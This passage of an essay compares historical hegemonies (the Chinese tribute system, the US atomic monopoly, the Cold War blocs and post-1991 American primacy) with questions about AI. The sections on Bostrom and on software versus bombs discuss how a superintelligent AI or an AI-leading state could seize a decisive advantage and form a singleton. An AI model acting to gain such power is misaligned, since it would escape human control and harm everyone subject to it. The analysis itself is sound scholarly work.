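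A newer dataset, from Gigante, Stone and colleagues' *The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (2025), has a similar problem. It covers 1598 to 1894, so it begins just as Hideyoshi's war ends. The paper describes relations in the region as often tenuous and based on shared interests. Their later essay for Foreign Affairs, *The Lessons of the Long Confucian Peace* (2026), instead attributes the peace mostly to Confucianism. It counts 22 fights among the Confucian states and calls this four percent of nearly 200 conflicts, though 22 out of 200 would be 11 percent.

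These counts cannot separate the effect of China's accepted rank from the effect of its strength, because China had both for nearly the whole period. Kang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that they cannot test whether hierarchy brings peace, because their data include no period when China and Vietnam were not in a hierarchy.

### Power, rank and shared culture

Yuan-kang Wang's *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) examines earlier centuries, when China was not always the strongest state. It shows that the Song dynasty treated the Liao, a northern empire of about equal power, as a formal equal. After 1127 the Song were weaker than the Jin, a state founded by Jurchens, and became vassals of the Jin emperor. The Chinese accepted a lower rank than people they considered barbarians, so culture did not decide which state ranked highest. Wang concludes that the tribute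 system depended mainly on power.

Shared culture was not enough to keep the peace either. The first Ming emperor put Vietnam on a list of countries his descendants must not invade, but his son invaded it eight years after his father's death. Vietnam drove the Ming out in 1427. Hui thinks China later left both Vietnam and Korea alone largely because they had shown that they could resist.

Peace also did not require Koreans to think their overlord legitimate. Korea and the Qing never went to war again after 1637, although much of the Korean elite despised the dynasty for generations. The Qing sent the hostages home in 1645, reduced the tribute over time and left Korea to govern itself. Koreans found these terms tolerable, and rebellion would have been suicidal. This is the most serious difficulty for Kang's claim about consensus, since peace with the Qing lasted about as long as peace with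 the Ming, whom Koreans had admired.

The case shows that a weaker state can defer to a stronger one for centuries without being conquered or occupied. The Ming never made war on Chosŏn, and the Qing did but left no army behind. Some of Chosŏn's obedience, mainly between 1623 and 1637, also went beyond what fear and profit would explain.

Shared culture may well have been a condition of that extra loyalty. Korea had submitted to the Mongols in 1259 after decades of invasion, and it took back its lost northern territory in 1356 as their power declined. But it stayed with the Ming through their decline, at the risk of its own destruction. Koreans shared the Ming's Confucian learning and regarded the Mongols as alien conquerors, but the Ming had also rescued Korea from Japan, and the Manchus had become a dangerous new enemy on Korea's border. The two episodes can't show how much of the loyalty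 came from culture and how much from gratitude or fear of the Manchus.

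## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. This is the closest precedent for one state alone holding a technology that others thought might be decisive. Structural realists would expect other states to hurry to build their own bombs or to combine against the United States. Hierarchy theorists would expect the same of a rival, but would expect states under American protection to accept some American direction in return.

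### Few bombs and few bombers

The stockpile was small for most of the period. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* give different counts.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
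| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The United States was thought to need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Both counts pass 400 only in 1951, so by that estimate the United States never had enough during its monopoly.

Most of the early weapons were sets of parts. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs, but none was fully assembled, and the armed forces had no teams to put them together. When President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile that year, someone in the room thought he "looked grim and gray". Hardly anyone else knew what the stockpile contained. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

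It was also doubtful that the United States could deliver its bombs. In mid-1948 only about thirty bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay had his crews practise an attack on Dayton, Ohio, and by his account not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. That May a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not think this alone would make the Soviet government surrender, or keep the Red Army out of Western Europe.

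### The Soviet response

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He had spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the American bomb, and the first Soviet device copied the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. But the historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Soviet scientists had begun working out the physics in the middle of the war, and that shortages of uranium and heavy industry slowed them most. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium for the Americans and their partners. Stalin had prospectors search Central Asia for more, took industrial plant from Central and Eastern Europe, and sacrificed the needs of a very poor population. This internal balancing placed an enormous burden on a country that had just lost more than 20 million people.

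In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority to control uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. The United States would eliminate its own bombs, but only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build any (Carnegie Endowment 2005). An earlier American report had avoided the question of enforcement. Baruch added set penalties for violations and insisted that no country should be able to veto them, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

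The Soviet government wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, with inspection to follow. Each side was therefore asking the other to make itself vulnerable first, and neither could enforce the other's promise. The Baruch Plan would have created an authority above states in this one field, but Soviet leaders could see that the Americans and their friends would have a majority in it. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

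The plan probably never had much chance. Stalin had started his bomb programme ten months before Baruch presented it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, finds that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, but does not conclude that they thought agreement was possible or even desirable. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

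The monopoly did not stop Stalin from testing the Americans either. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Americans and British supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have been one reason he never had the transport planes shot down, but the fear of another world war would have been enough to deter him without it.

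All of this fits balancing, but both views expect that of a rival, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

### Britain builds its own

Britain is a better test, because it was a close ally and had helped to build the bomb. A secret agreement of 1943 required the consent of both the president and the prime minister before either country used the bomb. But in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with close allies. American officials also argued that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure and conflict with the proposals for international control.

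Two months later, British ministers discussed building a plant to produce uranium for bombs, which would cost £30–40 million over five years. The two main economic ministers said the country could not afford it. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, replied, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* explains that the official minutes omit the remark, and that historians know of it only because a scientific adviser at the meeting recalled it on television in 1982. The adviser also remembered Bevin saying that he did not want an American secretary of state to talk to any later foreign secretary the way one had just talked to him.

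GEN 163, a special committee of British ministers, held its only meeting on 8 January 1947 and authorised work on a British bomb. The ministers in charge of spending were not there. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

The British wanted a deterrent against the Soviet Union that did not depend on American goodwill. They did not fear an American attack, so this was not balancing against the United States in the ordinary sense. *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history of the decision, notes that NATO was still more than two years away. Prestige mattered too, but Britain paid for its own weapons partly because it could not be sure of its friends, which is how Waltz said states behave.

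Clement Attlee, the prime minister, also rejected the American objections. He insisted that the British government should decide whether to put a nuclear plant in Britain, which meant denying that Washington had any right to a say. Hierarchy theorists can fairly reply that the United States had promised Britain no protection in January 1947, so there was no bargain to give it authority over Britain. But Britain kept developing the bomb after it got an American guarantee in 1949. If it accepted any American authority by then, that authority did not cover whether Britain should have nuclear weapons.

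### Western Europe looks for a protector

Most other governments in Western Europe wanted more American involvement. In March 1948, shortly after communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Norway asked Britain and the United States what help it could expect if the Soviet Union pressured it. France's foreign minister wrote to Washington to ask for closer military cooperation. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty the same month, partly to show the Americans that they were worth helping, and NATO followed in April 1949.

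Waltz's simplest rule, that secondary states join the weaker side, fits this period poorly. The United States had the bomb and about half of the world's industrial output, yet Western Europe aligned with it. Walt's version, that states balance against threats and not just power, fits much better, because the Red Army was in the middle of Germany and the Americans were across an ocean. According to *Sword and Shield*, the Soviet Union had a little over 3 million troops in 1947 and the United States had about 1.5 million.

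The requests for help also fit the first half of Lake's exchange of protection for obedience, but by August 1949 these governments had not had much time to show whether they would accept orders in return.

### Why the monopoly did not become rule

The small stockpile partly explains why the United States did not use its monopoly to rule other countries. Doing so would also have required soldiers, and the American public wanted them home. The armed forces shrank from about 10 million in wartime to 1.5 million in 1947. Congress put nuclear weapons under a civilian commission. In 1948 Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not like other military weapons, because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

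American leaders also did not know how long the monopoly would last. In September 1945 Groves told officials that the Soviet Union might need seven to ten years to build a bomb in peacetime conditions, and two months later he told the Senate that it would probably need closer to twenty if it worked in complete secrecy. Many physicists guessed about five or six years. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than a year after that estimate.

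Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviets would take longer to build a bomb. Groves knew about uranium supplies and thought little of Soviet engineering, but he failed to allow for how much hardship Stalin was willing to impose. Forecasters also kept predicting "five years" each year. If American leaders had known that the monopoly would end in August 1949, they might have tried harder to exploit it, though it isn't clear what they could have done with so few bombs.

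### Arguments for preventive war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who thought the United States should fight, or threaten to, before its advantage disappeared. Von Neumann is supposed to have said that if others proposed to strike at five o'clock today, he would ask "why not one o'clock?" (quoted in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*).

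After the Soviet test, Time's *Background For War* (1950) argued that American superiority would never be greater than it was then. Building more bombs than the Soviets would not preserve it, because a few hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to destroy the centres of American industry. Waiting would therefore give the Soviet Union time to take away the main American advantage. This argument follows naturally from Waltz's picture of states that cannot count on one another's restraint.

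The strongest practical objection to preventive war was that it probably would not have worked. The Harmon committee had doubted that bombing would bring surrender, and the Red Army could have occupied Western Europe in response. Even after winning, the United States would have had to police a vast and hostile country, or bomb it again whenever it started to rebuild. NSC-68, an American strategy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly on such practical grounds and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

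The moral objection to preventive war influenced American politics. The historian Gentile describes a powerful American ideal of never striking first, which made leaders who favoured preventive war cryptic about it. When the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, openly called in August 1950 for a war to compel cooperation for peace, the government disowned his speech.

Timing was also a problem for the advocates, because the United States may never have had a chance to disarm the Soviet Union without heavy losses. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb, but the United States had only about ten. By 1951 the United States had more than 400 and the Soviet Union perhaps two dozen, but by then a war could have brought atomic attacks on American allies.

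### What Bostrom drew from it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He treats the atomic monopoly as a loose precedent, suggesting that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have gained one, between 1945 and 1949 and for some time afterwards. Given the stockpile figures, this is hard to believe for the first three years but more plausible for the early 1950s.

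Bostrom sees two ways the United States might have created a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear industry, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have bargained for a stronger United Nations with no vetoes and a nuclear monopoly of its own. He regards the Baruch Plan as a version of this. The second route needed Soviet consent, and Stalin had little reason to give it while he expected to have his own bomb soon.

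Bostrom then gives several reasons why someone who could seize control might hold back. Governments rarely gamble everything they have for a small chance of gaining much more, and they are unsure how an unprecedented act will turn out. People who seize power together also have to worry that a smaller group among them will push out the rest. Conquest also takes lives and money. Bostrom argues that most of these restraints would be weaker for a superintelligent AI acting as a single agent. Conquest could also take fewer lives and less money for a human government if its lead were so large that it could disarm every other country without killing anyone. He concludes that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton.

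The leaders of a state that merely uses AI would still be cautious and might still quarrel, so the only clear difference from Truman's situation is that they might be able to disarm rivals with fewer deaths and less risk. But much of what restrained Truman's government was the prospect of killing millions of people in a war it might not win. Its restraint is therefore poor evidence of what a government would do if it could disarm its rivals without bloodshed.

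### Where software differs from bombs

Every atomic bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, so the American stockpile took four years to grow from a handful to a few hundred at most. A country with a powerful AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow, and Bostrom suggests that there may already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies when the first such system appears. That country might therefore avoid a period like 1945 to 1948, when the United States had a monopoly but could do little with it.

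A monopoly on AI software might also end within hours of a theft, because software can be copied. Soviet spies could steal a bomb design, but Stalin still needed mines, reactors and factories to build the weapon. Someone who stole a finished AI system could run it straight away on suitable computers, although advanced chips are scarce too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to espionage, particularly by China.

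Rapid improvement could have the opposite effect. Suppose a rival stays twelve months behind the leader. If capability doubles every year, the leader is twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is about 4,000 times as capable, and a stolen copy soon becomes obsolete unless the thief can improve it as quickly. Shulman (2011) notes that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. He argues that if AI sped up progress enough, gaps of months or years would let the leader secure its monopoly, and that doing so would take far fewer resources and lives than keeping the American nuclear monopoly would have.

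There may also be no AI equivalent of a first nuclear test to show other governments where they stand. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap between the two sides is what matters. In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the Soviet explosion, so Truman knew that his monopoly was over. A government might not learn that a rival had caught up in AI until the rival used its new capabilities.

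## The Soviet and American blocs in Europe, 1945 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union came out of the Second World War in similar positions. Each was far stronger than any European state on its side of the continent, and each soon saw the other as its main rival. Yet the Americans joined an alliance, NATO, whose members mostly ran their own affairs, while the Soviet Union built an *informal empire*, controlling much of its neighbours' domestic and foreign policy although they remained formally sovereign. *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (Lake, 1996) asks why the two states chose so differently. Bipolarity explains why each wanted allies, but not why one controlled its allies so much more than the other did.

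### Lake's cost model

Lake's answer comes from the economic theory of the firm. A carmaker can buy screws from whoever sells them cheapest. But if only one factory can press the doors for its new model, the factory's owner can threaten to stop deliveries unless the carmaker pays more. To prevent this, the carmaker might sign a long contract with the factory or buy it. No contract covers everything that could happen, so it matters who has the right to decide in the cases it leaves out. Lake calls this right *residual control*. Each member of an alliance keeps it, while in an empire the dominant state has most of it.

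A state's partner can also behave opportunistically by leaving the fighting to others, changing sides, starting a war and dragging its ally in, or demanding a better deal at a bad moment. The expected loss is the chance of such behaviour multiplied by the harm it would do. More hierarchy lowers this loss because the partner has less freedom to misbehave. But it also raises the cost of governing, since the dominant state has to watch its subordinates more closely and either pay or force them to submit. In Lake's model, the dominant state picks the arrangement with the lowest total cost.

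The numbers in this example are invented. Washington would lose 50 if an ally defected, and Moscow would lose 100. The chance of defection is 60 percent in a western alliance and 80 percent in an eastern one, and an empire would cut it to 10 percent on either side. An alliance costs 5 to run and an empire costs 40.

| | Expected loss from opportunism | Cost of governing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
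| West, alliance | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| West, empire | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| East, alliance | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| East, empire | 10 | 40 | 50 |

An empire costs 35 more to govern than an alliance in both the west and the east. In the west, an empire would reduce expected losses by only 25, so the alliance costs less overall. In the east, it reduces them by 70, so Moscow would prefer an empire unless governing one cost more than 75.

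Lake warned that the model would be very hard to test. Wikisum's *Lake*, a set of student notes on the article, lists his three reasons: the costs are hard to measure, states act on their estimates of the costs, and we see only the arrangement a state chose. The last problem seems the most serious to me, since anyone who knows that Moscow chose an empire can suppose that an alliance would have cost it more. Lake therefore offered the two blocs as an illustration of the model, not a test of it.

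The model is also about what the dominant state chooses, not whether others accept its right to command. Lake developed his account of relational authority later. In this earlier work, a hierarchy can rest entirely on coercion, so the existence of a Soviet informal empire doesn't by itself show that Moscow had authority over the states in it.

### Why the costs differed

Lake (2001), in *Beyond Anarchy: The Importance of Security Institutions*, explains these differences in cost. Moscow wanted to fight any future war as far west as possible. A gap anywhere in its line of buffer states would have let an enemy through, so each state could have demanded large concessions in return for its cooperation. Moscow also needed unusually few resources to establish and maintain an empire. The Red Army had already occupied most of the region while defeating Germany, and the communist rulers Moscow installed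 had so little support at home that they needed Soviet backing to stay in office.

At first the Soviet Union profited from Eastern Europe. Lake cites an estimate that it took nearly $1 billion a year out of the region until 1956. Kramer (1999), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, puts the net transfer at about $15 billion over the first postwar decade, roughly what the United States gave Western Europe in reconstruction aid under the Marshall Plan.

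The Americans had more room for error. If the Soviets attacked, they planned to fall back gradually towards the edges of Europe and then mobilise, so hardly any single ally was indispensable. Ruling Western Europe would also have meant turning against governments the Americans had just fought a war to restore.

This explanation is plausible, but fitting two cases after the fact is weak support for it. Comparisons within each superpower's own dealings are more persuasive. In the Pacific, the United States depended on an unbroken line of bases, much as Moscow depended on its buffer, and Lake finds that it was more hierarchical there than in Europe. It occupied Japan, then kept a weak protectorate over it, and had another protectorate in the Philippines. The Soviet Union let Finland govern itself as long as it stayed out of hostile alliances. Finland had twice fought the Red Army hard, so it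 would have been difficult to govern.

Lake also tries to measure each bloc's importance by how strongly the other side reacted to it. In January 1948 Truman asked Congress for $9.8 billion in new military spending. The next month communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Congress eventually approved $13.9 billion, about 42 percent more than he had first requested. Washington also dropped its resistance to a formal alliance with Western Europe. When the NATO treaty followed in 1949, Soviet military spending rose by only about 20 percent. Lake concludes that the Soviet Union's informal empire changed international politics more than NATO did.

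The timing only partly supports him. Kramer dates the large expansion of American forces in Europe to after North Korea attacked South Korea in June 1950. Soviet control of Eastern Europe helps explain why the Americans signed a treaty, but it does much less to explain why they then sent so many troops to back it up.

### East Germany, a sovereign state under orders

East Germany is the best evidence that the Soviet Union had real authority over another state. In June 1953 a protest by East Berlin building workers grew into an uprising in hundreds of towns, and Soviet tanks put it down. Nine months later Moscow declared East Germany sovereign. It had a government, an army and eventually a seat at the United Nations. But its leader, Walter Ulbricht, needed Soviet consent before he could close the border in Berlin in 1961, and Erich Honecker needed Leonid Brezhnev's backing to replace him in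 1971. In 1984 Honecker called off a visit to West Germany because the Soviet leaders objected, and he did not go until 1987.

Wendt and Friedheim (1995), in *Hierarchy under anarchy*, argue that the usual theories rule out hierarchy between sovereign states in advance, commonly by assuming that such states cannot have authority over one another or that each state decides for itself what its interests are. In the book version of their argument, they treat sovereignty as a set of rights that other states recognise. A state can hold those rights and still be subordinate to another, much as an adult who is legally free to choose a career may still do what his father tells him.

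Their more ambitious claim is that Soviet authority shaped what the East German state was and what it wanted. In August 1989, for example, Otto Reinhold, a leading party theorist, said that a capitalist East Germany would have no right to exist next to a capitalist West Germany. Poland would still have been a distinct nation without communism, but East Germany's rulers had no such alternative, so Moscow seldom had to force them to share its aims.

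A simpler explanation is that these rulers were unpopular and needed Soviet troops to protect them from their own people. Both explanations predict obedience as long as Moscow wanted communist rule to continue unchanged. Their predictions differ once Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, began to favour reform. A government that felt bound by Moscow's wishes should then have reformed at least a little. Honecker's government refused, and in 1988 it stopped the distribution of *Sputnik*, a Soviet magazine that had become too frank about the past. Gorbachev never ordered Honecker to reform, so the refusal wasn't open disobedience, but it suggests that East Germany's rulers cared more about keeping power than about any duty to follow the Soviet Union.

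### When members stepped out of line

Hungarians rose against their communist government in October 1956, and the new prime minister, Imre Nagy, agreed to bring back rival parties. On 31 October the Soviet leaders decided to crush the revolt. The next day, as fresh Soviet troops crossed the border, Nagy announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact, the alliance Moscow had set up in 1955. The Soviet army attacked Budapest on 4 November. Some 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting, and the new government hanged Nagy in 1958.

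Alexander Dubček, who became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party in January 1968, was more careful. He relaxed censorship but promised to stay in the Pact. Kramer, working from the records of the Soviet Politburo, finds that its members doubted the promise. In May the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that Czechoslovakia was turning into "a second Romania", which would be enough to destroy the Pact. On 21 August the Soviet Union invaded together with East Germany, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria.

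Soviet leaders then claimed a duty to intervene wherever socialism was in danger, a position known in the West as the Brezhnev Doctrine. In public they insisted that they had defended Czechoslovakia's sovereignty and were not interfering in its affairs, but a secret report that the Politburo approved in November called sending troops "the most extreme act of interference there can possibly be". Even with hundreds of thousands of soldiers, Moscow could not make Czechoslovaks accept its right to choose their rulers. It failed to put together a government of its own choosing after the invasion and had to restore Dubček for several months.

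France's quarrel with NATO went differently. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that he was withdrawing French forces from the integrated command, under which an American general would have led them in a war. He also gave foreign troops about a year to leave France. They left, and NATO moved its headquarters from near Paris to Belgium, but France remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty. Lake notes that this had little visible effect on NATO's defence plans, which fits his view that no single western ally was essential.

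These three cases make the contrast look neater than it was. Albania stopped taking part in the Warsaw Pact in 1961 and formally left in 1968, and Romania refused to join in military exercises. Moscow invaded neither, but Albania shared no border with any other member, and Romania's rulers kept a tight communist dictatorship at home. The United States also coerced its allies. In the same week that Soviet troops attacked Budapest, Britain and France were invading Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. Washington forced Britain to stop by withholding financial help while the pound was falling, though Britain never had to fear an American invasion.

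Lake now sees more hierarchy in the west than he once did. In 1996 he used Western Europe as his example of a relatively anarchic arrangement. *How to Run an Empire* (Lake 2020) instead pairs Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany, with Adolfo Díaz, a president of Nicaragua who governed with American support. *Indirect Rule* (Lake 2024) counts Western Europe among the places where the United States ruled through friendly local groups with roughly the same goals.

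West Germany fits this description better than France does. In 1954 Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, and the army his government then raised served under NATO command. The older and newer descriptions can both be right if American authority was partial and varied among allies. But the same two kinds of cost lead to an alliance in one version and indirect rule in the other, so the model's conclusions depend heavily on judgement about costs that nobody has measured.

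### Two alliances and one rivalry

A structural realist can explain most of these events without mentioning authority. Each of the two great powers gathered allies to balance the other and controlled those allies as far as its strength allowed. On this view, the Soviet Union was harsher with its allies because its advantage over them was larger. According to Kramer, even in the mid-1980s the Soviet economy was three to four times the size of all the other economies in the Soviet trading bloc combined. The United States had no such advantage over Western Europe, so it had to bargain.

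Kramer takes this argument seriously and reports the political scientist Ned Lebow's comparison with ancient Greece. Democratic Athens bullied its allies, while militaristic Sparta ran its alliance by consensus because it was not strong enough to dictate. An ideological explanation would predict the reverse. The United States was also more domineering in Latin America, where its advantage was greater, than in Europe.

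He still thinks power is only part of the explanation. West European governments had asked for American protection, and their voters kept electing parties that supported it, so Washington had little need to force them. This is only a weak objection to realism, since states facing a common threat often want the same things.

The Soviet bloc's economies are a bigger problem for Waltz, who expected states under competitive pressure to copy what works for their rivals. The bloc's members traded mostly with Moscow and little with one another, and they kept central planning for years after it was plainly causing them to fall behind the West. Kramer finds that Soviet leaders before Gorbachev never considered giving up central planning.

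### The test of 1989

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that every nation should be free to choose its own system, and announced that some Soviet troops would leave Eastern Europe. People soon tested whether he meant it. Poland had a non-communist prime minister by August 1989. In September Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, while the more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. By the end of the year communist parties had lost their monopoly on power in all of Moscow's six remaining allies except Bulgaria.

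This comes unusually close to an experiment. The Soviet Union could still have crushed these movements, and Kramer observes that the structure of international politics had not changed between early 1985 and late 1989. But Moscow had become less likely to use force. Loyalty also brought considerable rewards. Lake cites an estimate that Soviet subsidies to Eastern Europe were about $17 billion a year by the 1980s. If a sense of duty had mattered much, some of these countries should have kept their Soviet-backed systems for at least a while, but they abandoned them within months.

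So Soviet control over ordinary people in the east rested mainly on fear. This is consistent with Lake's later theory, in which authority depends on the subordinate state's citizens, because these citizens had shown in 1953, 1956 and 1968 that they did not accept Soviet authority. It is harder to reconcile with Wendt and Friedheim's account, though they could reply that the Soviet Union had real authority over East Germany's rulers but never over its people.

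Not all the allies rushed to leave the Warsaw Pact. Poland's new government stayed in at first, partly because it feared that a united Germany might reopen the question of Poland's western border. This fear reflected interest rather than duty, and it eased once Germany confirmed the border in 1990. The members dissolved the Pact in July 1991.

Realists explain why the allies obeyed better than they explain why Moscow let them go, since a great power worried about its survival should be reluctant to give up its buffer. The political scientist William Wohlforth argues that Soviet leaders had realized their country was in decline and could no longer afford the rivalry. Kramer replies that this doesn't explain why they retreated peacefully, since a declining power might also fight to keep what it has.

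Lake's model offers a partial answer, because both of its costs had shifted since 1945. *The Empire Strikes Back* (Bunce 1985) described the ideal colony as easy to control, cheap to administer and highly valuable, and argued that Eastern Europe had turned from an asset into a liability. Soviet nuclear weapons had also made a buffer less important for deterring an invasion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the expected loss from opportunism in an eastern alliance had fallen from 80 to 40, while the cost of governing an empire had risen from 40 to 60. An alliance would then cost Moscow 45 and an empire at least 60, so Moscow should have preferred the alliance. But it ended up with no alliance at all. The model covers only the dominant state's preferences, and by 1990 the decision belonged to countries that wanted to leave.

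### Why NATO lasted

Many structural realists expected NATO to dissolve, as the Warsaw Pact did. Mearsheimer argued in 1990 that if NATO existed to balance the Soviet Union, its members should drift apart once that threat was gone. However, every member stayed in the alliance.

Kramer argues that the Warsaw Pact lost its purpose when the communist governments fell, because it had existed largely to keep them in office. NATO survived, in Kramer's account, because it had become associated with democracy as well as defence, and its members were still democracies. Waltz later argued more bluntly that NATO survived because the United States wanted to keep its hold on European foreign and military policy. This is surprisingly close to Lake's current view of American rule, except that Waltz would attribute that hold to power.

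NATO's survival up to 1991 is much weaker evidence that Washington had authority over its allies than the Soviet bloc's collapse is that Moscow lacked it. East Europeans had been giving up free elections, open borders and control of their own economies, so only a very strong sense of duty could have kept them loyal once the threat of force had gone. West Europeans were giving up very little. They could cut their armies and still keep American protection in case Russia became dangerous again, so even a government that felt no duty to Washington had good reason to stay.

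## American primacy since 1991

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving the United States as the only great power. Structural realists expected others to emerge soon. In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), the American political scientist Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would make the world multipolar between 2000 and 2010.

Waltz was more cautious about dates. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) he named three candidates for great-power rank, "Germany or a West European state, Japan and China", and expected the United States to stay ahead for some years. He still thought then that bipolarity had survived in an altered form, because Russia could look after itself. By 2000 he accepted that the system was unipolar, but he called unipolarity the least durable arrangement. He argued that a dominant power weakens itself by taking on too many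 tasks abroad, and that weaker states worry about what it will do later even if it behaves with restraint. He was sure that a balance would return but held that theory "cannot say when".

Others expected American primacy to last longer. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the period "the unipolar moment" in 1990, thought equal powers might appear in "another generation or so". Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. According to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), this argument challenged a consensus that had lasted through the 1990s.

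| Forecast | What it said | Record by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Krauthammer, 1990 | Equal powers in about a generation | Roughly right, if China counts as an equal |
| Layne, 1993 | Multipolarity between 2000 and 2010 | Wrong |
| Waltz, 1993 and 2000 | New great powers, probably including China and Japan, at no stated date | Right about China, wrong so far about Japan and Europe |
| Wohlforth, 1999 | No challenger for many decades | Right for about two decades, disputed since |

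In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne wrote that his and Waltz's predictions "were wrong", though he still thought the reasoning behind them was right.

### What other states did

NATO had 16 members in 1991 and has 32 now. Many of the new members are former Soviet allies that asked to join. No two major powers have signed a treaty to defend each other against the United States. China and Russia came closest in February 2022, when they declared a friendship with "no limits", but neither has promised to fight for the other.

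America's richest allies also cut their armed forces. Germany's defence spending fell from about 2.5 percent of national income in 1990 to about 1.2 percent in 2014, while Japan's stayed near 1 percent. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the United States spent $997 billion on defence in 2024, slightly more than the next nine countries together. Four of those nine (Germany, Britain, France and Japan) were its treaty allies.

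Some structural realists reply that nobody should have expected a coalition. In an exchange of letters by Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues, Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent argue that states under anarchy rely on themselves, whereas an alliance means relying on others. They studied the great powers from 1816 to 1990 and found that these states responded promptly to their rivals' military build-ups and innovations about 80 percent of the time. They found only six clear cases of balancing by alliance, five of them in wartime.

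That makes the lack of a coalition against the United States much less of a problem for Waltz's theory, but the lack of a military build-up becomes a bigger one, because Germany and Japan were disarming or not expanding their forces while the United States kept an unprecedented lead.

Layne offers three reasons for the mistake. Structural realists overlooked that American power gave second-rank states reasons to align with Washington as well as to resist it. They also missed the internal problems that limited what Russia, China, Germany and Japan could do. Finally, they did not appreciate that balancing against a dominant state is harder than balancing against a rising one. These reasons are sensible, but Layne found them after the event, and accepting the first means abandoning much of Waltz's argument.

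### A lead too large to balance

Wohlforth's explanation is that once the strongest state passes a certain threshold of power, resisting it becomes too great a burden for other states. The same reasoning applied in the three-state example, where A was at 60. Brooks and Wohlforth's *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) added that since 1990 Russia had declined further and Japan had stagnated.

The argument is partly true by definition. Wohlforth defines unipolarity as a system in which a counterbalance is impossible, so if one forms, the system was not unipolar. The empirical claim is that the United States had enough power to make a counterbalance impossible. In economic terms, this is doubtful for the 1990s. At 1995 exchange rates, Japan and Germany together had a larger economy than the United States, about $8.1 trillion against $7.6 trillion. The yen was unusually high that year, and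 neither country had nuclear weapons, but they could have afforded far more arms than they bought.

The size of the American lead explains Russian and Chinese caution fairly well. It explains much less well why allies that were expected to be uneasy let their own armies shrink, since a state that cannot match a stronger one can still try to depend on it less.

### Whether diplomacy counts as balancing

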